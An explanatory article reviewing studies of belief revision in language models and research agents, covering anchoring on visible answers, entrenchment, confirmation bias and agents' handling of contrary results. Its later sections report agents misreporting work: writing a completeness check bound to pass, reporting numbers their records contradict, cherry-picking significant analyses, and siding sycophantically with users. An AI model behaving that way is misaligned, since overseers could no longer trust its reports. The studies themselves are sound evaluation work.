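Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and University College London, separated the two failures in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked a model a question, recorded its answer and confidence, and then deleted the answer from the conversation before asking again. This method would not work on people, because they would remember their first answer, but the model has only the text it receives.

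Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered questions with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, rescaled to match how often it was right. In a second prompt, they either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". They also told it about an invented adviser, described as another language model with an accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its own answer left out. The model answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of these conditions.

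Gemma changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent of the time when it was visible. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21. Gemma could have worked out everything in the answer again from the question, so it was counting the same evidence twice.

Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.75 in its answer, and then an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, so the odds that the answer is right should fall from 3:1 to 9:7, a probability of 0.56. When its answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount, which in this example would take it to 0.27. When the adviser agreed, Gemma raised its confidence by only 1.1 times the correct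 amount.

The table compares four models. A confidence error is the model's average confidence minus the probability given by Bayes' rule. GPT-4o and o1-preview answered a harder version of the questions. OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to measure o1-preview's confidence.

| Model | Changed answer after opposing advice, answer hidden | Changed answer after opposing advice, answer visible | Weight given to opposing advice, answer hidden (1 is correct) | Confidence error: answer visible, no advice | Confidence error: answer hidden, opposing advice | Confidence error: answer visible, opposing advice |
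|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 39% | 2.58 | +0.21 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 39% | 3.40 | +0.14 | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 84% | 2.44 | +0.14 | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| o1-preview | 82% | 36% | – | – | – | – |

In the last column, the two errors push confidence in opposite directions. They cancel out for Gemma 3 27B, which ends with almost exactly the right confidence, while GPT-4o's confidence ends far too low. Gemma 3 27B would have looked like a good reasoner in a test that only showed models their own answers.

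If an adviser is right half the time on a question with two options, its disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a model's confidence in its answer. When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its earlier answer, it usually switched to such an adviser's answer unless its own confidence was above 0.77. An ideal reasoner would follow a disagreeing adviser only if the adviser's accuracy exceeded the reasoner's confidence. With advisers who were right 60 per cent of the time, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above 0.92, and with those who were right 70 per cent of the time, the threshold was 0.96. The prompt's statement that the model could change its answer doesn't explain the switching, because the prompts without advice also included it, and Gemma's average confidence on those prompts was almost exactly right when its answer was hidden.

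In an easy task about which of two numbers was even, Gemma was shown a wrong answer as if it were its own and changed it 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for its real answers, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it saw. The effect of seeing the answer also persisted with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, so it did not depend on the model having to recall facts from training.

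Gemma's tendency to keep an answer it could see disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told it that the answer came from another model of similar size. It then changed the answer about as often when the answer was visible (33.2 per cent) as when it was hidden (31.3 per cent). They conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself, and suggest that it also treats its earlier answer as a stand-in for the evidence behind it. Relying on an earlier answer makes sense for a person who has forgotten the reasons for it, but it doesn't help a model that still has the whole question in its input.

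### Telling evidence from disagreement

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear, makes belief revision hard to measure. A model that drops a wrong answer after an objection may have understood the objection or may only be agreeing with whoever raised it. *BeliefShift* (2026) makes the same distinction for assistants that track a user's opinions over several sessions, where a recorded change may come from new information or from the assistant's own bias. A prompt that suggests a verdict can sway automated judges in a similar way.

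Kumaran and colleagues argue sycophancy alone can't explain their results. They would expect a sycophantic model to overweight agreement as much as disagreement, and to be no less likely to change its answer when it can see that answer. They think training on human feedback may still have made the models too sensitive to contradiction, but they did not compare these models with ones trained without it. The advice also came from another model, and advice from a human user might have had a different effect.

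A test can separate revision from giving in by adding a new statement to every problem but making it relevant in only some of them. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, did this in an early test called Belief-R, based on a 1989 experiment on people by the psychologist Ruth Byrne. In one item, a student will study late in the library if she has an essay due, and she does have one due, so it follows that she will study there late. The researchers then add one of two premises. The first is "If the library stays open then she will study late in the library", which is a reminder that the library might be closed, so the expected answer becomes that she may or may not study there. The second is that she will study late if she has some textbooks to read. This only gives her another reason to go, so the original conclusion should stand.

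Belief-R has 1,074 items that require a model to revise its conclusion and 670 that require it to keep it, and a model's score is the average of its accuracy on each kind. Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. Most could draw the initial conclusion, but the best overall score was only about 50 per cent. A model that never revised, or one that always answered "may or may not", would also score 50 per cent, because it would get every item of one kind right and every item of the other wrong. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, and asking for written reasoning made little difference.

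Some of these errors may be defensible. The question asks what necessarily follows if the premises are true, and in strict logic the first two premises guarantee that she will still study in the library. To get the expected answer, a model has to guess that the speaker did not mean the first premise so strictly. Five people judged each item, and the researchers dropped about a third of the items because fewer than four of the five agreed. The second question also lists all the premises again, so Belief-R tests whether more information leads to a different conclusion, not whether a model will abandon an answer it can see it has given. Whether the model could see its earlier answer made a large difference in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment.

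These scores are from models more than two years old. *DeltaLogic* (2026) reduces the ambiguity by making one small edit to the premises of a formal logic problem, so logical rules determine the new correct answer. It tests whether a model changes only the conclusions the edit affects, but it covers a single revision, not a series.

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) tested revision in a setting closer to ordinary use. A model estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The researchers then kept the record and the model's earlier assessment fixed while adding weak, moderate or strong signs that the patient's breathing was getting worse or better. Stronger evidence produced larger revisions in 99.9 per cent of the worsening cases and 97.6 per cent of the improving ones. Neutral or repeated information changed the estimate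 little on average. The model therefore did revise its earlier assessment in response to evidence, but this check does not show whether the revisions were the right size, and their size differed between worsening and improving cases.

### Predicting the next change of mind

A model can also become more confident in a conclusion while it is only thinking. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) use the term "belief entrenchment" for the tendency of beliefs to move further in the direction they already lean, whatever the evidence. Their measure uses the Bayesian rule that Dorst questions, which says that a reasoner's current probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. If a reasoner follows this rule, nobody should be able to predict its next change of belief from its current belief.

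To test this, the researchers take many questions and fit a straight line:

change in belief = M × prior + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive slope means beliefs above the average tend to rise relative to those below it. The table shows two reasoners who each assign 0.2 to two claims and 0.8 to two others.

| Prior | Reasoner A's later beliefs | A's average change | Reasoner B's later beliefs | B's average change |
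|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 and 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 and 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 and 0.90 | 0 | 0.75 and 0.95 | +0.05 |

A's slope is zero, and B's is (0.05 + 0.05) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.17. B moved against its original leaning on two of the four claims, so its entrenchment appears only in the average of its revisions.

He and colleagues used forecasting questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Six models reasoned step by step, and in other runs two copies of a model debated each question. These are the slopes for step-by-step reasoning without special instructions:

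| Model | Forecasting | r/ChangeMyView | Paper acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2025) | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

All but the first figure differ significantly from zero. A slope of 0.1 means that the gap between a claim at 0.8 and a claim at 0.2 widens by an average of 0.06 in a single step of reasoning. The drift can grow over a long chain of steps. Across all the instructions tested, 51 of the 54 slopes for step-by-step reasoning were positive.

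Telling models to consider that they might be wrong barely helped. The average slope was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instructions. Debate removed any clear sign of entrenchment in forecasting but not in the other domains. Llama 4 Maverick had the steepest slope in the study, 0.25, when it debated paper acceptance and was instructed to be critical. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model tested, was the least entrenched overall.

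### What a positive slope can mean

The rule about expected beliefs concerns the reasoner's own expectations. Across real questions, the slope should be zero only if the first answers are also well calibrated. Suppose that a model is underconfident, giving 0.7 to claims of which 80 per cent are true and 0.3 to claims of which 20 per cent are true. It then sees a test that comes out positive for 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. Bayes' rule takes a prior of 0.7 to 0.90 after a positive result and 0.37 after a negative one. Among the claims at 0.7, 68 per cent of results will be positive, so the average later belief is

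0.68 × 0.90 + 0.32 × 0.37 = 0.73.

The claims at 0.3 likewise fall to 0.27, which gives a slope of about 0.16. That slope is steeper than any in the table of models, even though every update was exactly right. The model moved towards the extremes because its first answers were not extreme enough. Overconfident first answers have the opposite effect and can hide real entrenchment. Probabilities that are all too low, as Igoe and colleagues found in biology, mainly affect the constant.

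Random error in measuring the prior also lowers the slope. If a reading is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have fallen. When true priors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the readings have an independent error of 0.05, a perfect reasoner will get a slope of

−0.05² ÷ (0.2² + 0.05²) ≈ −0.06.

This is as large as many of the slopes that He and colleagues report, so noise alone could have hidden an effect of that size.

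Their readings came from a separate model, usually GPT-4o, which read the list of reasoning steps and gave a probability for each one, starting with a blank step before any reasoning. It was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score partly measures how persuasive GPT-4o finds the text, which may differ from how confident the original model is. GPT-4o also received all the steps at once. If later steps influenced its reading of an earlier one, the earlier belief would already be closer to the later one, making the slope too high.

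Other judges mostly agreed with GPT-4o. Its readings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, who each checked about 20 problems, and at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models. Careless reading is therefore an unlikely explanation, but one-sided text could have swayed all the judges in the same way.

The best evidence that the slopes reflect bad reasoning comes from forecasting, where the outcomes are known. Combinations of model, prompt and method with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, combinations with a slope near zero scored slightly better than answering 0.5 every time, and those with a slope of about 0.04 scored worse. The link remained after the researchers controlled for differences between models and prompts. It counts against underconfidence as the main explanation, because correcting underconfidence should improve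 accuracy. But the link is a correlation, and something else could make a forecaster both entrenched and inaccurate.

He et al. did not show the same link for paper acceptance, perhaps because committees' decisions are erratic, and r/ChangeMyView has no outcomes to check. These two domains have the steepest slopes. Acceptance decisions could still settle part of the question. If 85 per cent of the papers that a model first rated at 0.8 were accepted, a rise in its average rating for them to 0.85 would be a correction.

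The score also does not seem to detect sycophancy. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 for flattering its users had slopes of 0.016 in forecasting and 0.070 on r/ChangeMyView, close to those of the version that replaced it. The prompts were not identical, however.

### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model that becomes entrenched as it reasons may have settled on its answer before it started, and its reasoning may only justify that answer. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for this in three small models, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B. They first recorded the probability that a model gave to each option of a multiple-choice question without reasoning. They treated probabilities more concentrated on one option as a sign of a stronger initial belief. The model then wrote out its reasoning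 and answered again, and four larger models voted on which option the reasoning supported.

The detailed analysis covers Mistral's answers to everyday questions, such as what people do with a guitar. When Mistral was confident in its first answer, it wrote shorter reasoning that more often supported that answer and gave fewer reasons to reject the alternatives. If that first answer was wrong, the final answer was usually wrong too. Reasoning lowered Mistral's accuracy on these questions from 71 to 69 per cent, but raised it from 22 to 34 per cent on algebra problems.

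Wan and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, but part of it is what a good reasoner would do. A model that is rightly sure of an answer has little reason to discuss the alternatives, and strong beliefs should be harder to change than weak ones. The pattern is a bias only if strong beliefs are harder to change than their accuracy justifies, and the study does not measure that.

In another experiment, the researchers had one model read reasoning written by a second model. They chose cases where the reasoning was complete enough to support an answer but contradicted the reader's first answer. The table shows how often the reader adopted the answer the reasoning supported.

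| Questions | Model reading the reasoning | Strong initial belief | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | OLMo2 | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| Everyday knowledge | Mistral | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| Social situations | OLMo2 | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| Social situations | Mistral | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Written reasoning can evidently change an answer, even one the model strongly favoured. But when the models had strong beliefs, they often read an argument for one option and still chose another. Some of those choices may have been right, since the researchers scored agreement with the argument whether or not it was correct.

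A common test for after-the-fact justification checks whether a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Wan and colleagues found that answers stayed the same mostly when the model's initial belief was strong, whereas final answers that did not follow from the reasoning were more common when it was weak. An unchanged answer and an answer that ignores the reasoning are therefore different problems. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the reasoning was an after-the-fact justification, because someone who guesses a sum correctly and then works it out gives the same answer twice, even though the working was genuine.

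*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked two competing beliefs inside two models as they generated text. Suggesting a false answer to a model strengthened its belief in that answer and weakened its belief in the original one. The relative strength of the two beliefs was related to which answer the model gave. This is consistent with the view that an answer can form before the model states it, but the relative strength also shifted during generation, so the answer was not necessarily fixed at the start.

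How much the reasoning affects the answer probably depends on the task. In Filbry and colleagues' protein example, Gemma 4 31B found the exact probabilities only when it could reason in writing, so the written calculation must have produced them. A question about guitars needs no calculation, and a model may add little to its first impression except reasons for it. The three models in Wan and colleagues' study also wrote only one short passage per question. Reasoning models often write at length and change direction partway through, so the results for Mistral may not apply to them.

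## What do automated research agents do with results that contradict them?

A research agent produces much of its own evidence, and it may get a result that contradicts its hypothesis many steps before it reports a conclusion. The conclusion seldom shows how the agent handled that result, so researchers have to read the agent's traces to find out.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, did this as part of a project with more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. In four of the domains, the agent mostly carries out a known procedure, such as simulating a material or operating an atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning the synthesis of a molecule, requires searching through many possible routes. In the other three, the agent needs hypotheses to identify a molecule from its spectra, find out which metal ions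 are in a solution, or work out a hidden network of resistors from measurements between pairs of points.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two simple scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in one stream of text. In the other, it makes tool calls in a separate structured format. Neither scaffold required the agent to keep a list of its hypotheses. The agents did well on procedures when the task included guidance, but on the broadest versions of the ion and spectroscopy tasks, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60 per cent. The choice of scaffold made little difference.

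### How a trace becomes a graph

Ríos-García and colleagues studied the agents' reasoning in a balanced sample of ReAct traces, chosen because they contain written reasoning. The paper puts the full sample at 626 traces, so the rates below do not describe all 25,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each trace in two passes. It first marked what each message did, such as stating a hypothesis, running a test, receiving evidence, judging the evidence or committing to an answer. It then drew arrows between these steps. An arrow can run from a hypothesis to its test, from a test to its result, from a result to a judgement it informs or a hypothesis it contradicts, or from an old hypothesis to an updated one.

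A program then searched the graphs for patterns. Evidence counts as "not taken up" if no arrow leads from it to a later step, and a trace has no belief update if no arrow connects a hypothesis to a revised version of it. The table shows the share of traces with each pattern.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not taken up | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
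| A hypothesis never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief update | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unrepaired | – | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

The text of the paper's appendix gives different figures from the table for two of the models and does not explain the difference. For example, it reports revision after refutation in only 4 per cent of Claude's traces and 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. The table's figures are probably the intended ones, because they average to roughly the overall rates. From these rates, Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the agents carry out scientific procedures without the habits that make science self-correcting.

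### A structure that the spectrum ruled out

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule, partly from its proton NMR spectrum, in which the size of each signal indicates how many hydrogen atoms produce it. The agent proposed an isopropyl ester, in which one carbon atom carries two methyl groups, and simulated its spectrum. The simulation gave a signal from six hydrogens at 1.46 ppm, but the real sample had a signal from three hydrogens at 1.43 ppm.

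The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester", and correctly inferred that the carbon atom carried one methyl group instead of two. Two messages later, it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, arguing that "simulations are approximations and can have errors".

Doubting a simulation can be reasonable, but while a simulator may put a signal in slightly the wrong place, it can't change the fact that two methyl groups contain six hydrogens. The agent also listed a four-peaked signal at 5.05 among its key evidence for the ester. Four peaks indicate three neighbouring hydrogens, whereas the corresponding hydrogen in an isopropyl group has six neighbours and would give seven peaks, so this was a second result against the structure. The agent had taken only about ten turns, and the tasks allowed at least 20, so it had room to try a structure with one methyl group. It had chosen a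 good test, noticed the result and at first weighed it correctly. It went wrong only at the last step, when it kept its conclusion despite the result.

### How much the rates prove

The 68 per cent figure is the share of traces with at least one unused result, not the share of results that agents ignored, so it depends on how long the traces are. If an agent leaves one result in 20 unused at random, a trace with five results has a 23 per cent chance of containing an unused result, and a trace with 20 results has a 64 per cent chance. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate even though it was the best of the three models, since it also tended to make the most tool calls.

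Agents may have had no reason to use many of the results they left unused. The labelling rules count every tool output as evidence, even a notice that a file has been saved. Evidence went unused in 82 per cent of traces in the procedural domains and 60 per cent in those that require hypotheses. The rate would be expected to be higher in the procedural domains if much of the unused evidence was routine output. Likewise, an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no need to update it, so some of the 71 per cent without an update may have reasoned well.

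The labelling model also had instructions to leave out an arrow when it was unsure, and a missing arrow counts as unused evidence. It read the trace about 20 messages at a time, so it may have missed some later uses of early results. Even the paper's example of unused evidence is debatable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, then simulated a molecule that was not on the list because it had two carbon atoms too few. The agent used the list poorly but did not ignore it altogether, since it had written that it would focus on the entries with a methyl ester group.

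Three experts checked the labels on 25 traces. They agreed with the model on 95.7 per cent of the items and with one another on 92.6 per cent. But they accepted nearly every label, and two people who each rejected 4 per cent of labels at random would agree 92.3 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.067, so the experts hardly agreed on which labels were wrong. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one half, which gives 0.853. The experts were judging labels that the model had produced, so their review provides little evidence about arrows the model left out.

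The table's most direct measures of how agents handle contrary results are less bleak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 41 per cent of its traces and left a contradiction unrepaired in 23 per cent. For GPT-4o, the figures were 21 and 24 per cent. A trace can count towards both figures. GPT-OSS-120B's low rates are hard to interpret because 41 per cent of its traces contained malformed output.

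Ríos-García and colleagues also started agents partway through earlier runs. When they replayed nearly all of a failed run in the ion or spectroscopy tasks, the agent succeeded at most 12 per cent of the time. They take this as a sign that earlier errors make it hard for the agent to change course. In the ion task, however, replaying the run also repeats its experiments, which use up a limited sample, so some agents may have had too little sample left to correct the mistake.

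All three models are now old. The method also covers only what they wrote, so a model that considers a result without writing about it will appear to have ignored it. A test that changes the data and checks whether the conclusion changes avoids this problem.

### Newer agents and longer projects

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also turns traces into graphs, but it counts opportunities to revise an idea instead of counting traces. When evidence contradicts an agent's research ideas, the revision score measures the share of those ideas that the agent later repaired or explained. An agent with no contradicted ideas gets no score. A language model still does the labelling, but the program discards any label whose quotation does not match the trace exactly.

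In tasks where agents had to train a language model further, GPT-5.6 repaired or explained 43 per cent of its contradicted ideas, GPT-5.5 56 per cent, Kimi K3 62 per cent and GLM-5.2 67 per cent. An agent that writes "that did not work" and drops the idea has responded to the evidence, but it gets no credit unless it says why the idea failed. The agents therefore did not necessarily hold on to the remaining ideas. Claude Opus 5 got no revision score in any of its 12 runs, but the records left out its reasoning, so this does not show how it handles contrary results.

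Shi and colleagues also checked the improvements that agents claimed against the logged results, and found that only 16 to 29 per cent were real. This check does not depend on how much reasoning an agent wrote down, and it suggests that recent agents often claim more than their results support.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents each carried out all 15 follow-ups, with no time limit, and wrote a paper about each one. None of the 135 submissions met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed a check of whether the paper was an honest account of the work. In 85 submissions, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence.

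The researchers read 64 of the traces by hand. (They describe these as a sample of 105 submissions, though the full set has 135.) They found "lenient self-verification" in 58. This category covers agents that accepted a result despite contradictory evidence and agents that took a narrow check as proof of something broader, and the paper gives no separate counts for the two. In one example of the second kind, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. It then wrote a completeness check that used the launch program's list instead of the original plan. The check showed 41 out of 41 runs complete, and the missing experiments never ran. The check was bound to pass once the scheduled runs had finished, so passing it was no evidence that the plan had been carried out.

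In 34 of the 64 traces, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found that its new method did worse than the existing one when fitted to all the data, and again on three further materials. It wrote the paper around these results. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent stopped working towards the goal the scientist had set. But the agent seems to have treated the evidence soundly, since it accepted the bad results and reported them.

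The newest agents reported their results much more honestly. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers and never reported numbers that contradicted its records, while Claude Opus 5 passed on none and reported contradictory numbers in 14. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from a different company grade 30 of the submissions. It passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had, but ranked the companies' agents in the same order.

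Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. In these cases the agent had attached a real result to the wrong claim rather than inventing one, and a reader can't detect that error by searching the files for the number.

### Where a wrong hypothesis does its damage

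These studies analyze existing traces that differ in many ways, so they can't isolate the effect of a mistaken hypothesis. Xiao and Yu (2026) did so in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, and gave agents a question to answer from them. The agents could search the documents or open them to read in full, up to eight actions in total. In some runs, the user added a wrong guess: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

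The researchers knew which documents supported the right answer, so they could measure how often an agent's searches found one, how often the agent opened one, and how often it then answered correctly. The table shows how many percentage points each rate fell when the user supplied a wrong guess. The last column covers only runs in which the agent had opened a document that contradicted the guess.

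| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in finding contrary evidence | Fall in opening it | Followed the guess after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | none | none | none | 0–1% |

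The models made the same mistake in their final answers for different reasons. The two GPT-5.6 models seldom or never followed the user's guess once they had opened a contrary document, but their searches found such documents much less often. Qwen3-Next usually found them but didn't open them. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 opened them and often sided with the user anyway. The three larger Claude models showed no detectable effect.

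The GPT-5.6 result may simply reflect how the model searched. The search tool matches keywords, and GPT-5.6 Luna tended to include the guessed name in its searches, which brings up documents containing that name. Searching for the suggested answer is a natural way to check a guess, and is a positive test in Klayman and Ha's sense, but here it also hides documents about anyone else.

Telling models to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis had mixed results. The instructions raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points and led it to open contrary documents more often. They raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points, with almost no change in which documents it opened. MiniMax opened more contrary documents, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

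The hypothesis came from the user, so deference may explain part of the harm. When the agents stated their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent, though these hypotheses also differed in content from the user's.

To isolate the effect of an agent's earlier work, Xiao and Yu filled its history with ten steps along a false trail. Qwen3-Next changed to a more productive line of search in 23.5 per cent of these runs, compared with 87 per cent after ten neutral steps of similar length. Seven other models also changed course less often after the false trail, by 4 to 17 percentage points, and MiniMax was unaffected. Describing the work as another assistant's rather than the agent's own made no detectable difference. In contrast, Gemma no longer tended to keep an answer when Kumaran and colleagues attributed it to another model, so the effect of a false trail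 may have little to do with a model staying consistent with its own earlier work.

### Explanations made to fit the results

An agent can also accept a contrary result and then explain it badly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, had agents look for a way to tell muons from electrons using the arrival times of light in a simulated detector. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.6 received background notes that falsely claimed electrons produce the larger share of early light. All five found the opposite in their data and said so.

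One of the five then chose a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, and defended it with claims that contradicted its own tables. For example, it attributed a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds to the muon's path, but its table gave a total spread of 6.73 nanoseconds at the distance in question. Across 28 runs with three models, Eulig found seven in which the agent's result held up but its explanation contradicted the data or went beyond the conditions tested. These cases are few, but they show that an agent that corrects someone else's false claim may still fail to check its own.

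### Reporting the analysis that worked

An agent can also mislead by trying many analyses and reporting the one that came out best, even if every number and explanation in its report is correct. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated datasets in which nothing had any effect and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single test chosen in advance would give a statistically significant result 5 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54 per cent of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88 per cent, and the highest rate among the four was 98 per cent.

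A significant result from such an agent is therefore very weak evidence of a real effect. If a planned test detects a real effect 80 per cent of the time and gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time, a significant result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, or 12 decibans. For an agent that finds significance in 88 per cent of datasets with no real effect, the ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.88, or less than 1 deciban. The prompt invites the agent to pick the best-looking result, so the 88 per cent rate may not apply to an agent given a fixed plan.

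Nobody can rerun a human researcher on slightly different data, but an agent can be reset. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on random parts of the dataset and record when it chooses the same analysis again. They then calculate

selection multiplier = how often it chooses the analysis when the result looks at least as favourable ÷ how often it chooses it overall

corrected p-value = original p-value × selection multiplier

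The correction follows from Bayes' rule. When there is no real effect, a planned test gives a p-value of 0.03 or less 3 per cent of the time. If the agent is twice as likely to report the test when it gets such a value, they will make up 6 per cent of the p-values it reports. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings back to near 5 per cent.

The agents' behaviour varied on data from two published studies. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis of a minimum-wage study when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search on data about immigration and support for welfare, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Some agents also adjusted their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve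 the problem because they had decided which tests to count after seeing the data.

Reviewers can't easily tell from a finished report whether an agent chose its analyses or results selectively. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different personas analysed the same data and often reached opposite conclusions, in line with the beliefs they had been given. Most of the analyses were defensible individually. A majority of independent human experts approved 78 per cent of the reports, and AI reviewers approved 86 per cent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another 2026 study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this in passing or not at all, although their traces showed that they knew what they were doing.

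Agents don't always favour results that make a good story. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which researchers reviewed all the code and the raw model calls and found no hidden or misrepresented results. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, although seven of 11 people had expected the agent to cherry-pick or otherwise search for significance. Some collaborators thought the agents had settled on the negative results too soon.

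## Does a research agent's correct answer come from the data it was given?

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The options were PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. Zhang and Li gave the agent a dataset that recorded how active each gene was in each cell, but they had deleted PECAM1 from it. The agent looked for PECAM1 and wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list". It still chose PECAM1, as "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

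PECAM1 was the right answer, but the agent can't have found it by measuring PECAM1. Scientists mainly need such agents for questions that nobody has answered yet, where memory is little help. A benchmark score is a good indication of how well an agent will do that work only if its correct answers have evidence grounding, meaning they stay the same when the evidence is intact and change when someone removes or reverses it.

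### Three versions of the same data

Zhang and Li took their questions from BAISBench, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about the conclusions of published single-cell studies. For each question, they chose in advance a statistic to determine which answer the data support. For the endothelial question, the statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells, and the supported answer is the option with the largest difference. They then edited the data in three ways.

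| Evidence | Edit for the endothelial question | Answer the data support | Grounded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Shuffle the order of cells and genes, and rename the cells and donors | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 | None | Change the answer, or say that the data cannot decide |
| Reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | PAX7 | PAX7 |

For other questions, the researchers removed a group of patients or some of the cells of one type. After every edit, they recalculated the statistic on each file and on the raw counts to confirm that the edit had worked. During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name stored inside a compressed file, so the researchers ran all the files, including the originals, through a program that strips such traces.

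Reading the trace of a single run can't replace this procedure. Two agents could analyze the original file in the same way, write the same words and answer PECAM1, yet differ on the swapped file, where one would answer PAX7 and the other would still answer PECAM1. A grader who sees only the original runs must give both agents the same score. On the original data, Opus 5.5's trace looked like the work of a careful analyst.

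### Counting only grounded answers

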